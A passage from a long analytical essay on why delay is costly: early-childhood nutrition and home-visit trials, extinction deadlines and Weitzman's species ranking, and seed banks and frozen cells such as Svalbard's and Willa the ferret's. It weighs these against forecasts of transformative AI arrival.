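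Benefits other than wages were spread more evenly between men and women. Maluccio, Hoddinott and colleagues, in *The Impact of Improving Nutrition During Early Childhood on Education*, found that women who had atole early completed 1.2 more grades of school, and that both sexes scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in reading and non-verbal tests. The women didn't earn more. Hoddinott and colleagues suggest this is because most did low-productivity work, such as processing crops, where better skills may not raise pay.

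### Jamaica: food and play

In 1987 researchers enrolled 129 stunted children aged 9 to 24 months in poor neighbourhoods of Kingston, Jamaica, and randomly assigned them to four groups. For two years, families in one group received a weekly supply of milk-based formula. Families in the second had a weekly one-hour visit from a health worker, who used homemade toys and picture books to show the mother how to play and talk with her child. The third group got both, and the fourth got neither.

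The formula had no lasting effect on anything the researchers measured. In *Effect of the Jamaica Early Childhood Stimulation Intervention on Labor Market Outcomes*, Gertler, Heckman and colleagues (2021) think this was mainly because it came too late, when most of the children were over a year old and already stunted. Families also shared the formula, whereas children in Guatemala drank theirs at a village centre.

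The home visits started at the same ages and did have lasting effects. Researchers later traced 95 of the 127 children who had completed the trial, and by age 31 those who had received visits were earning more. The paper's summary gives the gains as 43% in wages and 37% in earnings, but in its results table 0.43 and 0.37 are effect sizes in standard deviations. The estimated effects on the logarithms of wages and earnings are 0.41 and 0.39, which correspond to gains of about 51% and 48%. Only 75 people had a recorded wage, and the results are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance even on a one-sided test, so the true gain could be much smaller. Nearly all of the gain went to women, the reverse of the Guatemalan result. Differences in the work open to women may explain some of this, but with samples this small, chance probably explains some of it too.

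The effects on the mind are better established. *Cognitive, psychosocial, and behaviour gains at age 31 years* (Walker, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reports an average IQ of 78 in the group that had visits and 72 in the group that didn't, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations. The visited group also had fewer symptoms of depression and used less alcohol and marijuana, but their average IQ was still 0.62 standard deviations below that of neighbours who had not been stunted as infants.

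The Jamaican trial is good evidence that visits in the second year of life can work. It doesn't show that later visits would fail, because it had no group whose visits began at age four or five.

### Bucharest: leaving an institution early or late

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, comes closer to testing the effect of age. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, its investigators recruited 136 children, on average 22 months old, from six institutions in Bucharest. They drew names from a hat to decide which children would move to foster families they had found and trained. The rest stayed in the usual care, and 72 children who had always lived with their own families served as a comparison.

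The foster children did better on many measures, and Psychiatric News' *Quality Family Placement Has Dramatic Impact on Child Development, AJP Study Finds* reports that their higher IQ scores and lower rates of mental illness lasted through two decades of follow-up. At four and a half, however, they still scored well below children who had never lived in an institution. The comparison between the two randomised groups probably understates the benefit of a family, since some children in the usual-care group also moved to families later. Many participants also dropped out, and *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* included only 89 of the original 136 at age 18.

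In the early IQ tests, at 42 and 54 months, children who had moved to a family before about age two scored higher than those who had moved later. But the investigators randomly chose which children would get a foster family, not the age at which each child moved, and the children who moved later had also spent longer in an institution. Studies of adopted children have the same problem. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* notes that children adopted at older ages tend to have lower IQs, but have usually also lived in an institution for longer.

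If institutional care does harm because children miss an early window, moving a four-year-old to a family is less urgent than moving a one-year-old. If the harm comes from the number of months spent in an institution, both should leave as soon as possible. The trial can't show which explanation is right, but delay does harm either way, so it makes sense to move every child quickly and the youngest first.

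Care in later years matters too. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the foster children coped better with everyday life, and that the quality of their care accounted for the difference. An early placement that breaks down after a few years may therefore do much less good.

### Evidence against sharp deadlines

One large attempt to repeat the Jamaican success produced cognitive gains that did not last. *Impacts 2 years after a scalable early childhood development intervention* (Andrew, Attanasio and colleagues, 2018) studied 1,419 children aged 12 to 24 months in 96 Colombian towns. Local women elected to represent families in a national welfare programme made weekly home visits for 18 months, using a curriculum based on the Jamaican one. When the visits ended, the visited children's cognitive scores were 0.26 standard deviations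 higher than those of children who received no visits. Two years later the difference was −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.17, which rules out an effect even a third the size of the Jamaican IQ gain.

Andrew and colleagues think the programme became weaker as it expanded. The Colombian visitors had much less supervision than the Jamaican ones, and once the visits stopped, parents in the programme played with their children no more than other parents did. The Colombian children were also poor but, unlike the Jamaican children, had not been selected for being stunted. Starting at the right age is evidently not enough, and a government that rushes out a weak programme to reach children before they are too old may gain very little.

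Test scores at five may not capture an intervention's full effect. In the American Perry preschool trial, early IQ gains faded, but the children earned more as adults. The Colombian children are about eighteen now and starting work. Tracking their wages would cost little compared with a new trial, and the researchers should do it soon, before automation makes the results harder to interpret.

Children can also catch up later. *Associations between physical growth and general cognitive functioning in international adoptees* describes brain scans in which children who had moved from institutions to foster care had as much white matter, the wiring that connects brain areas, as children who had never lived in an institution. Some programmes for older children also help. Donors support deworming schoolchildren largely because a trial in Kenya linked it to higher earnings in adulthood.

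But children who catch up on one measure may still be behind on others, and they sometimes fall behind again. *Psychosocial stimulation interventions for children with severe acute malnutrition* describes a group of severely malnourished children who received extra play and stimulation. Two years after leaving hospital, they had the same developmental scores as children who had never been malnourished. Fourteen years after leaving, their average IQ was 65, compared with 74 for the never-malnourished children and 56 for malnourished children who had not received the stimulation.

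Feeding programmes can fail at early ages as well as late ones. *Do nutrition and cash-based interventions and policies aimed at reducing stunting* found four studies, out of 17, in which extra nutrition didn't reduce stunting. One was of a school feeding programme for six- to eight-year-olds in Malawi, which fits the idea that feeding reduces stunting only at early ages. The other three were of supplements for children under two in Gambia, Ethiopia and Zambia. Some of those supplements contained only a single nutrient or were given for as little as six months.

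| Intervention | Best time to start | What a late start still offers |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a dense cataract present from birth | First weeks of life | Some useful sight, rarely sharp sight |
| Iodine | Before or early in pregnancy | Better thyroid function, but not the lost brain development |
| Cochlear implant for a child born deaf | Before about three and a half | Some hearing, though normal speech is unlikely after about seven |
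| Removing lead from homes | Before the child is born | No further harm, but little recovery |
| Extra food | From birth, perhaps from pregnancy, to about three | Little extra height, and an uncertain effect on wages |
| A foster family instead of an institution | As early as possible | Smaller gains |
| Home visits to encourage play | Second year of life, the only start that the trials tested | Unknown |

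Cataract treatment and iodine can't prevent permanent damage if they come too late, and lead damage is also permanent. Hearing treatment becomes less effective over several years and then mostly stops working. Feeding programs lose effectiveness quickly, probably by about age three. The benefit of a family home seems to shrink with delay but not disappear. Nobody has shown when home visits become less effective, or whether they do.

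AI might eventually reopen some of these windows. Researchers have restored some flexibility in the visual brain of adult rodents, and faster science could turn that into a treatment for people. But that possibility doesn't justify delaying surgery for a baby who needs an eye operation this month, because the operation is routine and her vision loss would be permanent if the treatment never came.

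### What one programme is worth without the wages

Early childhood interventions bring benefits at two different times. Children benefit immediately when they are ill less often or don't die of malnutrition or malaria. Higher wages come much later, from about 2043 for this year's one-year-olds. A donor who divides her budget between "fast" and "slow" interventions would have to put the same feeding programme in both groups.

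A rough model based on the Guatemalan results shows how much the value of a feeding programme depends on the wages. Suppose a programme costs $1,000 per child and lowers each child's risk of dying by 0.6 percentage points (both figures are invented). If saving a life is worth $100,000, as in the earlier bednet example, the lower risk is worth $600 per child.

Hoddinott and colleagues' best estimate of the income gain is $870 a year for men, and the model assumes nothing for women, which makes an average of $435 per child. If the gain lasts for 42 working years from the age of eighteen, its value today at a 3% discount rate is

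435 × (1 − 1.03^−42) / 0.03 / 1.03^17 ≈ $6,240

| | Value of earnings | Value of survival | Total | Total minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings kept | $6,240 | $600 | $6,840 | $5,840 |
| Earnings halved | $3,120 | $600 | $3,720 | $2,720 |
| Earnings removed | $0 | $600 | $600 | −$400 |

The programme breaks even if only 6.4% of the earnings remain. Toby Ord's 80% range for the arrival of transformative AI ends a hundred years from now, which leaves about a 10% chance that it arrives later, after the child has retired. That chance alone is enough for the programme to break even, even if AI would wipe out the wage gain on the day it arrived. If AI arrived in 2050, the median date for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, the child would have been working for seven years, and those years account for 26% of the value of her earnings.

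These conclusions depend on the $870 gain, which is very uncertain. If the true gain is a fifth of that, because the programme works less well at scale, the earnings are worth only $1,248 and 32% of them must remain for the programme to break even. The programme would then lose money if AI arrived in 2050. For a planner with long timelines, whether the programme will work as well as it did in Guatemala may matter more than when AI arrives.

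Survival programmes such as bednets mostly avoid this difficulty, because they are worth funding even if there are no future wages. The result for feeding programmes also depends on benefits the model leaves out. With no future earnings, the shortfall is $400 per child, so a government that would pay that much for better reading and an extra year of schooling for girls should fund feeding programmes whatever it believes about wages.

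### The dispute over future earnings

People who expect AI to arrive soon and go well often doubt programmes meant mainly to raise incomes decades from now. In the forum thread *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people*, the original poster argued that if industry hands more and more work to AI, economies will grow extremely fast, and donors should be much less excited about deworming. The poster thought that even if the gains from deworming add to those from AI, nobody can predict what a small change in someone's childhood will do in such an unfamiliar world.

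How much growth weakens the case depends on whether the wage gain is a percentage or a fixed amount. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. On that assumption, a 46% raise is worth as much to a rich worker as to a poor one, but a fixed raise is worth less as incomes grow. For a Guatemalan man earning $3,100 a year, a raise of $870 is worth about a third of a doubling. If growth had already made him ten times richer, it would be worth about a ninth as much. Nobody knows whether a percentage or a fixed amount better describes the effect of childhood nutrition, and if people lived on payments from the state instead of wages, there might be no wage gain at all.

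Someone replied that AI has to go well for poor people in developing countries, not just in general, since they have often waited a long time to benefit from new technology. The first writer countered that the Industrial Revolution had probably done more for them than any known health programme, and offered to bet on it. The other agreed that it had reduced poverty, but said this took a long time.

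The length of that delay matters a great deal because the child starts work in 2043. If transformative AI arrives in 2038, Ord's median, but takes twenty years to make her village rich, she would work for fifteen years before 2058, and those years account for about half the value of her earnings. A planner who expects the benefits to spread slowly could therefore still count a large part of the child's wages, even with fairly short timelines.

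A slow spread of AI could also hurt wages. According to Rethink Priorities, automation in rich countries may remove the low-wage factory jobs that have been the most reliable way out of poverty, and AI is already threatening work in call centres and data entry. Better-fed children might then grow up to find fewer good jobs, long before any general prosperity reaches them. Rethink Priorities also thinks governments may have less reason to invest in their people as automation makes ruling elites less dependent on workers, which would make outside funding for children more valuable. It still considers traditional health programmes important. However, it did not focus on superintelligence, so its view does not address the possibility that AI transforms everything by 2035.

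The strongest reply to the doubters is that early help does more than raise wages. A woman who reads well, is depressed less often and grew up in a family is better off whether or not she has a job. AI could reduce the value of some of these benefits, since better medicine might treat her depression cheaply in 2045. But if she had gone without early help, later treatment couldn't change the childhood she had. People who think a society owes every child a fair start will also think it owes this help to today's children, and that making a later generation rich wouldn't make up for withholding it.

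Both sides could accept that survival should count in full, wages less than they used to, and better health and ability somewhere in between. Neither position gives a reason to delay, since the loss to this year's one-year-olds would be far above any break-even rate. A government that is short of money can use the ages in the table to decide what to postpone. Missing a year of school meals probably does less permanent damage to an eight-year-old than missing a year of food does to an infant, although the eight-year-old still goes hungry.

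## Species loss: choosing what to save before extinction

Extinction is permanent, whereas a government that fails to feed this year's one-year-olds can still feed next year's. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, notes that life took several million years to recover after past mass extinctions, so nobody can plan on a replacement. The deadline for saving a species is also much harder to know than a child's third birthday, because biologists often learn that a species has gone only decades after its last member died.

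### Why the deadline is hard to see

The International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List is the main register of species at risk. Down To Earth reports that three Australian mammals and a Hawaiian plant were listed as Extinct at their first assessment. The list now covers 175,909 species and rates 49,505 of them as threatened, according to Artensterben, a German website on extinct species. But *The entanglement between the IUCN Red List and international biodiversity law* reports that it has assessed only 2% of known invertebrates, against 90% of land vertebrates. Nobody has therefore estimated how long remains to save most animal species.

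Even a well-known species can die out before experts finish ranking it for conservation. *Phylogenetic Analysis of Conservation Priorities for Aquatic Mammals and Their Terrestrial Relatives* compared 20 ways of ranking species, and the baiji, a river dolphin from the Yangtze, came first in all of them. A 2006 search of the river had already found none.

Biologists measure extinction in losses per million species-years, so a rate of 1 means one species in a million dies out each year. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* cites a current rate for plants of 18 to 26, against a natural background of 0.05 to 0.35. By those figures, plants are disappearing roughly 50 to 500 times faster than normal. In *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, Moore, Stokes and colleagues cite a rate for vertebrates since 1900 of at least 8 times the background.

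Biologists also disagree about whether extinctions are speeding up. Ceballos, Ehrlich and Raven (2020) say in *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* that the crisis is accelerating. Kristen Saban and John Wiens studied 912 documented extinctions and found that rates in most groups had fallen over the past century, as Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) found a similar slowdown for genera. They counted 102 genera lost since 1500, 76% of them confined to islands, and losses peaked between 1870 and 1910.

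The documented record supports Wiens and Saban, but its most recent years are the least reliable, because a species can be gone for decades before anyone declares it extinct. Adding the 37 other genera they list as possibly extinct raises the losses in some decades from the 1960s to the 2000s but leaves the worst decades unchanged. Past losses are also a poor guide to future ones. According to the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, invasive species on islands caused most past losses, while the main threat now is habitat destruction.

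After loggers clear most of a forest, some species survive for decades in patches too small to support them permanently. Ecologists call these doomed species an extinction debt. A common rule of thumb is that the number of species in a habitat rises with roughly the fourth root of its area, so clearing 90% of a forest eventually removes about 44% of its species. Suppose the forest began with 1,000 species and half of the remaining doomed ones disappear every fifty years. Of the 438 doomed species, only 57 will have gone after ten years. Someone who surveyed the forest then might think the clearance had done little harm, but letting enough forest grow back could still save many of the other 381. Ecologists disagree about how well the rule predicts real losses, so the delay matters more here than the exact numbers.

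### What a late rescue costs

A minimum viable population is the smallest population with a given chance of surviving for a given time, such as 95% over a century. No single number fits every species. Under an old rule, a population needs 50 breeding animals to avoid inbreeding in the short run and 500 to keep enough genetic variety for the long run, but many biologists now think both figures are too low. A single storm or disease can also wipe out a small population.

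North America's whooping crane recovered from a population far below either number. Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, records that its only wild flock grew from 16 birds in 1941 to about 150, a growth rate of roughly 4.4% a year. Guarding the flock's summer and winter grounds probably costs about the same for 16 birds as for 60, so the total cost depends mostly on how many years the guarding must last. At 4.4% a year, each halving of the flock before the rescue starts adds about sixteen years to the recovery. A rescue begun with 64 birds would have reached 150 in twenty years instead of fifty-two.

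The red-cockaded woodpecker shows how much money such a programme takes. It lives in the pine forests of the south-eastern United States and nests in holes it pecks in old living trees, most of which loggers had removed. Managers now cut artificial nest holes, move young birds between forests and burn the undergrowth. Moore and colleagues put federal and state spending on the bird at $583 million between 1993 and 2016, or about $24 million a year. In 2024 the government moved the species from endangered to threatened. There are now around 7,800 family groups, so the spending comes to about $75,000 for each group alive today, not counting the timber that landowners gave up.

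Many conservationists conclude that early action is far cheaper. The blog Southern Fried Science compares waiting to refusing a $10 bottle of blood-pressure pills and then paying for heart surgery, but offers no figures. Weitzman also suspected that it may be too late by the time a species counts as endangered. However, *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact* (Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier, 2014) cites evidence from Australian birds that each further cut in extinction risk costs more as that risk approaches zero. The best value is probably in species that are declining but still fairly common.

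### A dam, a valley and an unknown plant

In an invented example, a company could build a dam worth $100 million now, but it would flood the only valley where a certain plant grows. If the company waits ten years, the same dam would be worth $74 million in today's money at a 3% discount rate, so waiting costs $26 million. If it builds now, the plant is lost permanently, no matter what botanists would have learned about it later.

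Suppose ten years of research has a 10% chance of showing that the plant is worth more than the dam, and that the plant is otherwise worth nothing. Waiting is then better if the valuable plant would be worth at least $444 million. If the chance is only 1%, the plant would have to be worth about $3.5 billion. So if the quasi-option value of the research is below $26 million, the company should still build the dam, even though it can't undo the loss of the plant.

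It is easier to clear a forest in stages. *A Real Option Approach* models logging in Labrador, where an endangered caribou depends on the forest, and finds temporary logging bans attractive partly because they need not last long. Extinction debt, the delayed loss of species after their habitat is cleared, complicates the choice because clearing land today also changes how uncertain the value of the remaining forest is. *Optimal conservation, extinction debt, and the augmented quasi-option value* (Leroux, Martin and Goeschl, 2009) includes this effect in a model of Costa Rica and finds an additional quasi-option value. The size of that value depends on how strong the effect is.

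People seldom learn what a lost species would have been worth. One exception is the wolf, which settlers in North America wiped out over large areas to protect themselves and their livestock. *Option Value of Apex Predators* compares land north of Canada's Saint Lawrence River, where wolves survived, with land to the south, where they didn't. Wolves cut the share of road collisions that involve animals, mostly deer, by 38%, a benefit that people who killed wolves before cars existed could not have foreseen.

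Conservationists have more often pointed to undiscovered drugs. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, found that this gives companies little reason to protect any one species. A simple version of their reasoning starts with *n* other species, each with a chance *p* of containing a cure. One more species makes a difference only if it has the cure and none of the others do, which has the probability

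*p* × (1 − *p*)^*n*

The chance that an extra species has a cure found in none of 250,000 others is at most about 1.5 in a million. Even if the cure is worth $1 billion, the extra species is worth at most about $1,470 to the search. If cures are ten times more common than the rate that gives this maximum, it is worth less than $2, because another species will almost certainly have one. If they are ten times rarer, it is worth about $360. Simpson and colleagues estimated that land in the richest habitats was worth at most about $21 a hectare for drug research, far less than farmers or loggers would pay.

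Critics replied that companies don't test species at random. Chemists know which groups of plants tend to make active compounds, and in simulations where companies tested the most promising leads first, some places were valuable enough to pay for their own protection. *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research* (Simpson and Craft, 1996) noted that most earlier estimates had not considered the full benefit to society. The low estimates still seem right for one more beetle species among thousands of similar ones, but they can't be added up to value a whole forest. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* says that drugs may not be the main reason to save species. AI could raise or lower the value of wild species for drug discovery. Software that designs molecules from scratch would need fewer leads from the wild, while software that learns from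 natural genomes would make an unsequenced genome more useful.

### Weitzman's ranking

No budget will cover every species. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagined Noah with an ark too small for all the animals and worked out a boarding rule. Each species gets a score

*R* = (Δ*P* / *C*) × (*D* + *U*)

where Δ*P* is how much a project raises the species' chance of survival, *C* is its cost, *D* is how distinct the species is from its relatives, and *U* is whatever else people value about it. Noah boards species from the highest score down until the ark is full. The best plan is extreme, with full protection for some species and almost none for the rest. That result depends on the cost of each extra point of survival staying constant, so the rising costs of the Australian birds could overturn it.

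The rule can favor a safer species over a more endangered one. Weitzman's example is two African cranes, the grey crowned and the black crowned, which are closely related to each other but very distant from all other cranes. Experts gave the grey a 6% chance of dying out in the wild within 50 years and the black 19%. Moving one percentage point of survival probability from the black to the grey lowers the chance that both survive from 76.14% to 76%, but it also lowers the chance that both die out from 1.14% to 1%. Weitzman would make that trade because losing both would end a whole branch of the crane family.

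The US Fish and Wildlife Service, by contrast, ranks species by degree of threat first, then by potential for recovery, and then by distinctiveness, without considering cost. Moore and colleagues found that two fish, Chinook salmon and steelhead, received about 32% of all spending on listed species. Both are valuable to anglers and fishing fleets, so *U* seems to strongly influence spending in practice.

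Three crane species show how the score works. The values of *D* below are Weitzman's, scaled to add up to 100 across all fifteen crane species. The other figures are invented, and Δ*P* is in percentage points over fifty years.

| Crane | *D* | *U* | Δ*P* | Cost of full recovery | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping | 4.5 | 6 | 25 | $40 million | 6.6 |
| Black crowned | 8.7 | 2 | 10 | $20 million | 5.4 |
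| Siberian | 10.3 | 2 | 25 | $100 million | 3.1 |

The whooping crane ranks first only because Americans and Canadians are fond of it. Without *U*, the term for that fondness, the black crowned crane would rank first, since the whooping crane has several close relatives and one of them, the Eurasian crane, is very safe from extinction. The Siberian crane is the most distinct of the three but ranks last, because it migrates more than 5,000 miles through several countries and a full recovery would mean protecting wetlands along the whole route.

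### Keeping a few alive until better tools arrive

If AI makes it much cheaper to restore a wild population, a funder may be able to keep a small guarded flock alive now and pay for full recovery later. Suppose guarding the flock costs $1 million a year for twenty years, a present value of about $15 million, and removes all risk of extinction during that time. On Weitzman's assumption that each species faces a constant yearly risk, the whooping and Siberian cranes each have a 15.8% chance of dying out within twenty years without this protection, and the black crowned crane has an 8.1% chance.

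| Crane | *R* for holding, if better tools are certain | Chance of better tools needed for holding to beat full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Siberian | 13.0 | 24% |
| Whooping | 11.1 | 59% |
| Black crowned | 5.8 | 93% |

The Siberian crane moves from last to first, because holding avoids the cost of the migration route. On Toby Ord's timelines, transformative AI has about a 60% chance of arriving within twenty years. If there is an even chance that it then leads to tools that people pay for and use, the overall chance is 30%. That is high enough to justify holding for the Siberian crane, but not for the other species. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give transformative AI less than an even chance of arriving by then, so the overall chance is below 25% and holding would be marginal even for the crane.

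Shorter timelines also weaken the case for making safe species safer, which Weitzman found was strongest over long horizons. A funder who needs species to last only until about 2046 should give more weight to those that might go extinct before then.

Nobody knows how long species will have to be kept in captivity, and small populations lose genetic variation over time. A population with 20 breeding animals loses about 2.5% of its variation each generation. A crane flock of that size would lose around 5% over twenty years, but more than a fifth over a century. A mouse population of the same size that breeds every year would lose about 40% in the first twenty years. Frozen cells, which the next section covers, can slow that loss.

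Conservation spending can sometimes wait. Iacona, Possingham and Bode (2017), in *Waiting can be an optimal conservation strategy, even in a crisis discipline*, questioned the usual advice to spend conservation funds as soon as they arrive. According to the University of Queensland's *Biding time could improve conservation outcomes* (2017), agencies that use a delay to invest the money, train staff or study the problem can protect more species, sometimes in less time. This supports putting off the expensive restoration, but not the guards' wages if the flock would die without them.

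Many ecologists would object that this reduces conservation to keeping species in captivity, where they no longer play their ecological roles. Wolves in a zoo, for example, don't reduce collisions between cars and deer. Courtois and colleagues think Weitzman's formula suits zoos and gene banks better than wild habitats, because it ignores the ways species depend on one another. Suppose that each point of survival gained by a prey species adds half a point to its predator's chances, while each point gained by the predator takes a tenth of a point from the prey's. If the projects cost the same and work equally well, protecting the prey is better as long as the predator is worth less than 2.2 times as much. A holding programme also can't save unidentified species, which include most invertebrates.

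Keeping a species in captivity also carries a political risk, because a ministry with fifty cranes in pens may find it easier to approve draining their marsh. Even with better tools, there would then be nowhere to release the birds, so the bridging argument holds only if the habitat is protected as well. Stopping a clearance is urgent for the same reason as saving the last flock, and it protects thousands of unnamed species at once. Replanting cleared land is usually less urgent, but a pine planted in 2046 won't be old enough for a red-cockaded woodpecker to nest in until about 2120, unless AI finds a way to make trees age faster.

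## Seed banks, frozen cells and archives: storing what would otherwise be lost for good

Guarding a small flock of cranes for twenty years cost about $15 million in the example above. Freezing a few tubes of the birds' cells would cost a tiny fraction of that. The cells wouldn't replace living cranes and might never be used, but researchers would still have them to work with if the flock died out. People store seeds, glacier ice, recordings and laser scans for the same reason. Storing a sample now costs little, and somebody with better tools can decide later whether to spend much more on restoring or studying what it came from.

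### What a stored sample is worth

Storage works much like a financial option, whose buyer pays a little now for the right, but not the duty, to buy something later. A sample is worth storing if

*C* < *q* × *V* × *s*

where *C* is the cost of collecting the sample and keeping it, *q* is the chance that anyone will use it, *V* is what that use would be worth in today's money after paying for the restoration, and *s* is the share of the original that survives storage.

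Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs $50 to collect and freeze a variety of bean and $2 a year to keep it. At a 3% discount rate, storing it forever costs $117 in today's money. If a breeder who needed the variety would gain $1 million from it, and 90% of its usefulness survives, the variety is worth storing as long as the chance of anyone needing it is above about 1 in 7,700.

AI timelines hardly affect the price. A planner who thinks AI will make the sample unnecessary in twenty years needs only twenty years of storage, but she would still pay $80, because the sample has to be collected first. If she thinks AI will give breeders better tools, *q* and *V* go up.

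*V* includes only what the sample adds to everything else that will be available. Storing a bean in a fourth collection adds little if three others already hold it. Because the factors multiply, a sample is almost worthless if any one of them is close to zero.

Storage also splits a now-or-never project in two, as with the recordings of a language's last speakers. Only the collecting has to happen now.

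### How seed banks work

Seeds age more slowly when they are dry and cold. Seed bank staff collect ripe seeds from many plants to capture the variety's full genetic range, then dry them in cool air until water makes up about 5% of their weight. By old rules of thumb, each percentage point of water removed doubles a seed's life, and so does each 5 °C of cooling, though both rules break down at the extremes. Drying a seed from 12% to 7% water therefore makes it last about 32 times as long. The staff then seal the dried seeds in airtight packets and freeze them at −18 °C.

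Every few years, seed banks try to sprout some of their seeds. When the share that sprouts falls below about 85% of what it was at the start, they plant part of the sample and harvest fresh seeds. Syria's national seed bank keeps two sets, according to *البنك الوراثي في سوريا* by the state news agency SANA. Breeders use a set kept just above freezing, while a vacuum-packed set at −18 °C should last about 50 years.

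Seed banks fall behind most often on regrowing their seeds. According to *The Third Report on the State of the World's Plant Genetic Resources*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 2025, the world's seed banks and similar collections hold over 5.9 million samples, 24% of which need regrowing. Wild relatives of crops are especially hard to regrow, as are cross-pollinating plants, which staff have to keep from mixing with neighbouring varieties. A bank that puts off regrowing saves money for years without visible harm, then finds that the seeds are dead.

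Poor labels also make a sample less valuable. The same survey found that banks know the country of origin of only about 70% of their samples. A breeder looking for wheat that tolerates salty soil can't easily pick a promising sample if nobody recorded where it grew, though cheap DNA sequencing may recover some of that information.

Some plants can't be preserved as frozen seed. Cocoa, avocado and many rainforest trees have seeds that die when they dry out, and growers propagate bananas and potatoes from pieces of the plant because seeds would not reproduce the variety. Collections keep these species as living plants in fields, as plantlets in glass tubes, or as shoot tips in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. Fields are exposed to disease and storms, and plantlets need constant care. Liquid nitrogen would suit many of these species, but FAO reports that few collections use it.

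### Second copies and the seeds from Aleppo

A single collection can burn, flood or run out of money. In 2003 looters ransacked Iraq's seed bank after the American invasion, and thousands of local seeds were lost, according to Syria Direct's *بذور في مواجهة القنابل* (2026). The usual protection is to keep a second set elsewhere. The best-known place is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008 inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island. Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* explains that the permafrost and thick rock would keep the seeds frozen even if the power failed. In June 2026 the vault held 1,401,285 samples, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026).

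The vault has returned seeds on a large scale to the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA). ICARDA kept its main collection at Tel Hadia, near Aleppo, with old varieties of wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas from the region where people first farmed them. According to ICARDA, it sent the vault 116,476 samples between 2008 and 2014, about 80% of what it held in Syria. The last of these left Aleppo during the civil war. By 2015 the staff could no longer work at Tel Hadia, so they moved to Lebanon and Morocco and asked for the seeds back.

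They took out about 38,000 samples in 2015, 54,000 in 2017 and the last 24,000 in 2019. Each packet held too few seeds to share with breeders, so the staff had to plant them and harvest enough for a new collection. By October 2019 they had also sent 71,229 samples of fresh seed back to Svalbard. Crop Trust's *More than 50000 seeds withdrawn from seed vault* puts its contributions to shipping in 2015 and 2017 at over $75,000, less than a dollar per sample withdrawn. Regrowing the seeds cost far more because it needed irrigated fields, insect-proof cages and years of work.

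Looters and vandals wrecked the original site, and ICARDA lost every sample it had kept there. But SANA's *تأهيل بنك "إيكاردا" الوراثي في سوريا* quotes Zakaria Kahl, who leads a research team at ICARDA, as saying that no more than 2,000 samples are missing. The collection had about 150,000, so at most just over 1% was lost. The copies in Svalbard alone couldn't have kept the loss that small, because a fifth of the collection had never gone there, but other seed banks held much of that fifth.

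Replacing lost copies matters, as well as having more than one. Suppose each of two sites has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, an invented figure. A single copy has a 61% chance of lasting fifty years. With a second copy at the other site, the chance that at least one survives is 84%. If the owners also replace a destroyed copy from the surviving one, and take five years to do it, the chance is about 95%. ICARDA kept its seeds safe partly by returning fresh ones to Svalbard after the withdrawal.

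FAO found that 41% of samples worldwide had a safety copy at the end of 2022, up from 15% in 2014. That leaves about 3.5 million without one, though many of these are varieties that another bank happens to hold. Storage at the Svalbard Global Seed Vault is free, but a bank has to regrow old seeds, test them and pack them before it can send them, and many can't pay the staff to do that. The vault's *Celebration Meets Urgency at Latest Seed Vault Opening in Svalbard* (2025) reports that some banks still have no backups.

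Copying a collection is much easier before a crisis than during one. In October 2026 Ukraine sent 773 seed samples to Svalbard, its first shipment since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Only about 10% of its 154,300 samples are now there, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault*. Ukraine has also moved 51,000 samples to the west of the country, where they are safer than near the front but still in a country at war.

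### Frozen cells and the black-footed ferret

Animals have no seeds, so biologists freeze their sperm, eggs, embryos or pieces of skin. To store skin cells, biologists grow the cells in a dish, add a chemical that stops ice crystals from bursting them, cool them slowly and keep them in liquid nitrogen. The cells can stay alive for decades, and they contain all of the animal's genes.

The black-footed ferret, a small predator of the American prairies, shows what such cells can do. Biologists thought the species was extinct until a small population turned up in Wyoming in 1981. Every ferret born in the breeding programme before 2024 descended from seven animals, according to *Five Years Later* by Revive & Restore, a conservation group that helped clone the ferret. A female called Willa died in 1988 and left no descendants in the programme, but scientists sent samples of her tissue to the Frozen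 Zoo, a store of cells in San Diego.

Nobody could have made a ferret from Willa's cells in 1988. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell, was born eight years later. The people who froze the tissue preserved an option whose use they couldn't yet describe, and nobody used it for 32 years.

The method, called somatic cell nuclear transfer, starts with an egg from a domestic ferret. Technicians remove the egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all its genes, and insert one of Willa's cells. If the egg starts to divide, they place the embryo in another female, who carries it to birth. The first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born in December 2020, and Antonia and Noreen followed in 2023. Antonia had three kits in June 2024, one of which died soon after birth (Colorado Public Radio, *Endangered cloned ferret gives birth, in a first for conservation*, 2024). Four more litters, totaling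 twelve kits, were born in 2025.

Revive & Restore now counts 15 ferrets with Willa's genes and calls her the eighth founder. Smithsonian Magazine's *A cloned ferret has given birth for the first time in history* reports that her cells hold three times as much genetic diversity as living ferrets. The living population lost variation with each generation it spent at low numbers, while the frozen cells lost none. The clones also carry a little DNA from the domestic ferret that supplied the egg, but only mothers pass it on, so breeding from the clones' sons removes it.

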